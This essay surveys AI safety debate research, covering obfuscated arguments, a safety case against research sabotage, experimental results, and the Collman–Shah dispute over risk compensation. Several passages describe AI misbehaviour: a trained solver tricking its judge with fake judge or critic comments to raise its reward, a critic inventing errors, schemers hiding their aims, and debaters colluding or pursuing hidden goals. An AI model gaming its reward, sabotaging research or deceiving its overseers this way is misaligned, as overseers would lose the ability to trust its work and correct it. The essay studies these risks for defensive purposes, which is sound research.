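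For this to work, her argument has to be stable, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion. An argument with thirty independent steps that must all hold is not stable. Even if every step is certain, Bob can rate each one at 97.7% and conclude that the whole argument has only about a 50% chance of holding. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% reliable, are much safer, because at least two will be right about 97% of the time. The group proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. They left open how often there is enough, and whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

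When an honest Alice has no stable argument, she still gains nothing by lying, but she may be unable to establish the truth. The group therefore describes stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as getting true answers accepted, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 update. A possible reason is that the thirty-claim physics trees look much more like a chain of steps than like independent evidence.

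She did see some hope that the problem was rarer than it had seemed. Her honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on separate lines of evidence. She also wanted a protocol that could detect when debaters understood an argument well enough that they would have found any flaw in it.

Prover-estimator debate helps with Collman's problem only to the extent that asking humans smaller questions helps. It still takes the human verdicts on the smallest questions as given. When someone asked what would happen if people consistently rated gloomy claims as improbable, a member of the group agreed that systematic bias could break the scheme and called it a big issue. The member gave the example of automated safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new method will work. A judge who misreports a probability because the result would be good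 for the world would do the same kind of damage as a biased judge.

### A safety case with a place for the judge

The AI Security Institute had set out the wider argument a month earlier, in a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use). The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. This is close to the use of debate that Collman had named as the more likely crux, which was safely automating alignment research.

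The sketch makes four claims: (1) the agent has become good at debate, (2) being good at debate means it is mostly honest, (3) it will not become much less honest once deployed, and (4) the setting can tolerate some errors. To support the third claim, developers would keep training the agent during deployment. Besides a good set of rules, the second claim requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, some guarantee that training has explored the strategies that matter, and good human input.

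Prover-estimator debate partly meets the first of these needs. Collman's argument concerns the human input. A judge's input can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as the bias toward long critiques that Kenton and colleagues found in their model judge.

Tolerance for errors would cover a judge who occasionally breaks the rules for an extraordinary offer, but not the frequent lapses that Collman predicts at optimal play.

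## Do debate experiments show that the method works, and does the research reduce risk?

The theorems and Collman's question-ignoring argument both concern debaters far stronger than any that exist, so experiments can only show what weaker debaters do. Collman commented on two sets of experiments in 2024, and both times he worried less about the results than about what people would conclude from them.

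### Hidden stories and visible problems

Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the first set, using multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge couldn't see it. After reading debates, model judges got 76% of the questions right and human judges 88%, against 48% and 60% without debate. The team also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, and this became the paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. (LLMs are large language models.)

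When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can easily help by showing the judge the right passage. But the overseer of an advanced AI system may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Khan and colleagues had found that debate did not improve on the judge's own answers in tasks where the judge could see as much as the debaters. One difficulty was that models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer.

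Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on questions about a text and on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. When they assigned the adviser's answer at random, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. They also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. On questions about a text, debate helped judges who couldn't see the text, but it was no better than giving them the text. On the other tasks, it made little or no difference.

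Assigning answers at random puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the adviser has to defend a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. The judge believed it just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the equivalent debates, judges were slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones. That trade-off is useful in training, where every wrong answer the judge accepts is rewarded.

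But the team prompted existing models rather than training debaters for this study. The models' developers had already trained them to be honest, among other things. The team called the results weakly promising and said a full test would require training debaters.

### "Leads" or "led"

Collman objected to the title of the Khan paper. He wanted something closer to "In our experiments, Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Led to More Truthful Answers". He said he hadn't read the paper but was confident that it didn't contain the kind of general result implied by "leads" in the original title. He was thinking of people in AI governance who might see only the title.

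Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people in the field often get an exaggerated idea of results from titles and summaries. But he didn't think better titles would help much, and he considered this one basically fine given how little space a title has. The abstract bothered him more because it presented the benefit as general, and one of the paper's authors agreed to add caveats to it. Collman pointed out that changing "leads" to "led" would take no extra space in the title. He had no problem with a title like "curing cancer using x", which names an aim, but he objected to "x cures cancer" because it claims a result.

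Collman was right about the wording, and the next study gave his point some support. Kenton and colleagues tested stronger debaters on a wider range of tasks, and judges became more accurate, but by less than in the earlier work on hidden stories. It is less clear whether a different title would have changed anyone's decisions, and Collman gave no example of a misled reader.

He also asked for a different kind of research, into where, how and why debate fails. It didn't surprise him that debate works most of the time in some contexts.

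### Training debaters to win

Samuel Arnesen's team trained a model to debate the hidden-story questions by having it debate itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges, who still couldn't see the story, became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Julian Michael, who worked on the study, says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate was the only method the team tested with a significant effect of this kind.

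By 2026 researchers were training debaters on problems that the judge could see in full. In their 2026 mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver without a critic, so the judge saw only its solutions. This solver learned to trick the judge by adding comments to its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the team trained a critic alongside the solver, the trick didn't become common and accuracy stayed near its peak.

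The gain at the peak was small. The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a solver rewarded using the true answers. Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers who can't check the answers also can't tell when to stop training.

It isn't clear how much of this depends on having a real contest. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute, sampling many answers and keeping the ones the judge rated highest. On coding problems, this made the answers less accurate when there was no critic, and adding a critic prevented the loss. Selecting the critic's arguments in the same way made no clear difference. Arcadia's researchers suggest that they may not have selected the solver's answers strongly enough for a stronger critic to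 matter. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than none.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, more directly address Collman's question of when debate fails. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. Debate clearly helped in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

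*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compares four oversight games as the supervised system becomes more skilled than its overseer. Debate did best at a given difference in skill, but success became less likely in all four games as that difference grew. The debate experiments also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, so they can't show what happens if the debaters collude.

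The evidence on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is also mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although their arguments against their own beliefs could be more elaborate and of higher quality. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that debaters trained with prover-estimator debate settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator. Those models had only about a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

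People may benefit more from debate than model judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment on unfamiliar scientific topics in which, by design, about half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The mixed results for models are a concern for debate as a training method, because models would do most of the judging.

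Experiments now provide evidence that debate can improve training, at least for mathematics problems with checkable answers. There was almost no such evidence in 2024. But none of these experiments includes a debater that acquired its own goals in training.

### Could a useful method increase risk?

Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the 2024 Kenton paper. When the team posted it online that July, Collman asked whether they had an argument that research like this makes people safer. He expected that before such research produced something that worked, it would produce something that looked sound to many people and then failed catastrophically. He declined to suggest improvements to the paper because he thought they would at best reduce the number of warning signs.

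Collman was worried about risk compensation, where people take more risk because a safety measure makes them feel safer. Suppose developers put the chance of disaster from their next system at 20%, when it is really 30%. (These numbers are not Collman's.) Debate then fixes most of the problems they know about, so their estimate falls to 2%, but the true risk only falls to 25%. If they would have waited at 20% but go ahead at 2%, debate has made the system safer but has also led them to take a 25% risk of disaster.

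Shah replied that this looked like an argument against all alignment work. He argued that fixing some dangerous failures makes disaster less likely, even though others will always remain. Risk compensation could in principle outweigh that benefit, but he thought this should be considered unlikely without a reason to expect it. Collman answered that he wasn't against safety work, but wanted researchers to give risk compensation much more weight when choosing what to work on. He thought few of them took it seriously enough.

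Shah then brought up seat belts. He hadn't looked into the history, but he was willing to bet that nobody spent long analyzing risk compensation before putting them in cars, and safety work in other fields had mostly reduced risk without such analysis. If Collman's argument worked, it would imply that most of that work had done harm.

Collman agreed about the other fields and didn't claim seat belts had been harmful, but he thought AI was different. People who can build something usually understand it, and governments and companies rely on this without noticing, but AI developers can build systems they don't understand. Car makers also learn from crashes, whereas one AI failure may be final. A new generation of AI can often do kinds of things the last one couldn't, so experience with earlier systems is a worse guide than it is for a new car model.

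Shah still didn't see why any of this should make the effect large. Collman answered that research removes the risks people have noticed and leaves the ones they missed, so perceived risk can fall much further than actual risk. He argued that "being over-cautious around fire doesn't stop us from drowning," so overestimating some dangers doesn't compensate for missing others.

This mechanism is coherent, but Collman had no measurements of how far anyone's perception of risk had fallen. It also matters only for people who would have held back if they had been more afraid. Shah argued that if all work on building safe AI stopped, the race to build more capable systems would hardly slow down. Collman agreed, but he was thinking about futures in which countries had already restrained the most reckless developers and somewhat overconfident people were making the decisions. Debate research can also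 make people more worried. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit their judges by default, as theirs did with long critiques. That is the sort of finding Collman had asked for, and it came from a team that included Shah.

### What the alternatives are worth

Several of the risky actions on Collman's list were omissions, such as people might make by failing to push for stronger safety measures or international coordination. Shah called this opportunity cost, meaning that a weak measure can use up the will to adopt a strong one. How much that matters depends on how much people will give up for safety, how much time is left and whether the stronger measure is feasible. Shah was fairly optimistic about the first two and pessimistic about the third. Collman thought Shah had left out how much safety each measure would provide.

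When asked for numbers, Shah put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research and development, including academic research, at less than 5%, and said he should probably go below 1%. Collman didn't find these figures foolish. He thought he and Shah disagreed mainly about how necessary the stronger measures were.

Collman preferred research that assumes the worst about an AI system until someone can show otherwise. His examples included the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work and "guaranteed safe" AI, in which developers write a formal safety specification and try to prove that a system meets it. Shah found this preference puzzling because debate could itself serve as a specification, though it would rank low on the scale that supporters of guaranteed safe AI use. Collman was interested only in the top two levels of that scale. Shah put the chance that anyone would build transformative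 AI that way in the near future at far below 1%.

Collman didn't expect it either. He hoped that trying to write such specifications would reveal how hard the problem is and give regulators a standard to point to. He had already raised doubts with davidad, a leading advocate of the approach. He had seen no plausible version that was both achievable and sufficient, and he feared that a system cautious enough to be safe might do nothing. Davidad agreed that this was the most likely failure, but thought systems could avoid it on some valuable jobs, such as using robots to install solar panels. Collman was therefore holding debate to a standard that the approaches he favoured hadn't met either. But people can see when they have failed to prove a system safe, whereas they may not notice a hidden flaw in a debate system until it matters.

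Collman did not rule out using AI assistants to solve alignment. He gave roughly a 25% chance that a low-risk strategy of this kind exists without a huge slowdown in AI development. He was reluctant to put the chance that people would find and follow one as high as 10%, even ignoring the most reckless developers, because that would imply a 40% chance of success if such a strategy exists (0.10 ÷ 0.25), which seemed too high to him. If there were 25 years to get things right, he would favour most practical technical work, including debate.

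Shah and Collman ended their discussion disagreeing about whether technical work can do much to reduce the risk without extraordinary coordination, and neither expected to persuade the other. Shah accepted that if it can't, a lot of technical work, including debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate, but he thought it could. Collman thought that a realistic amount of work along current lines, in the time available, would leave some fatal failures in place.

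Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, read the exchange and concluded that mistaken estimates of doom had pushed Collman towards the view that only strategies for gaining power could work. Collman replied that he would gladly support other strategies wherever they would be effective. He guessed that most technical safety work does more harm than good in expectation, and said he was asking researchers to make a clearer case for their work.

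### Schemers in low-stakes settings

Peter Barnett suggested that Collman explain why he expected debate to fail. Collman replied that debate might still be useful for automating alignment research, but he didn't see how it dealt with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. He also knew of no research likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically.

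Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, thought that debate would probably be good enough against schemers slightly smarter than people if the stakes were low. In a low-stakes setting no single mistake is a disaster, so the system only has to behave well most of the time. Even a schemer has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, because training will remove whatever loses debates. Roger also thought that with enough practice as a judge, he would answer a technical question much better by listening to two far smarter people argue about it than by working it out alone.

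His case holds only if training can find the winning behaviour. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a schemer that never makes its best argument may never learn to make it. Roger recognised this as a serious problem for some tasks, but not all.

Kenton and colleagues provide a mild test. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes remarking that it was supposed to be wrong. But solving the problem was the easiest way to win, and by the end of training it was about as accurate as a solver with normal instructions. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, though the solver still improved. The solver's answers fit Roger's prediction, but a model that drops an instruction because following it lowers its reward may not drop a goal as easily. The team did not study misalignment that a model learns in training,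 which they left for future work.

Correct answers may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) deals with debaters who are honest and follow the rules but disclose information in the transcript to further a hidden aim. The judge could reach the right answer every time without noticing that aim.

Roger suggested training models to sabotage research in fields similar to alignment and seeing whether they succeed despite the developers' precautions. To test his claim about debate, developers could train a model to have the goal of making the research fail, put it through debate training, and then check its work on problems whose answers they already know. Repeating this with weaker and weaker judges would show whether sabotage appears gradually, which would give developers some warning, or all at once, as Collman fears. They would also need very many trials, because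 a model that sabotages one task in ten thousand could pass most tests and still be unsafe for any job where a single failure is unacceptable.
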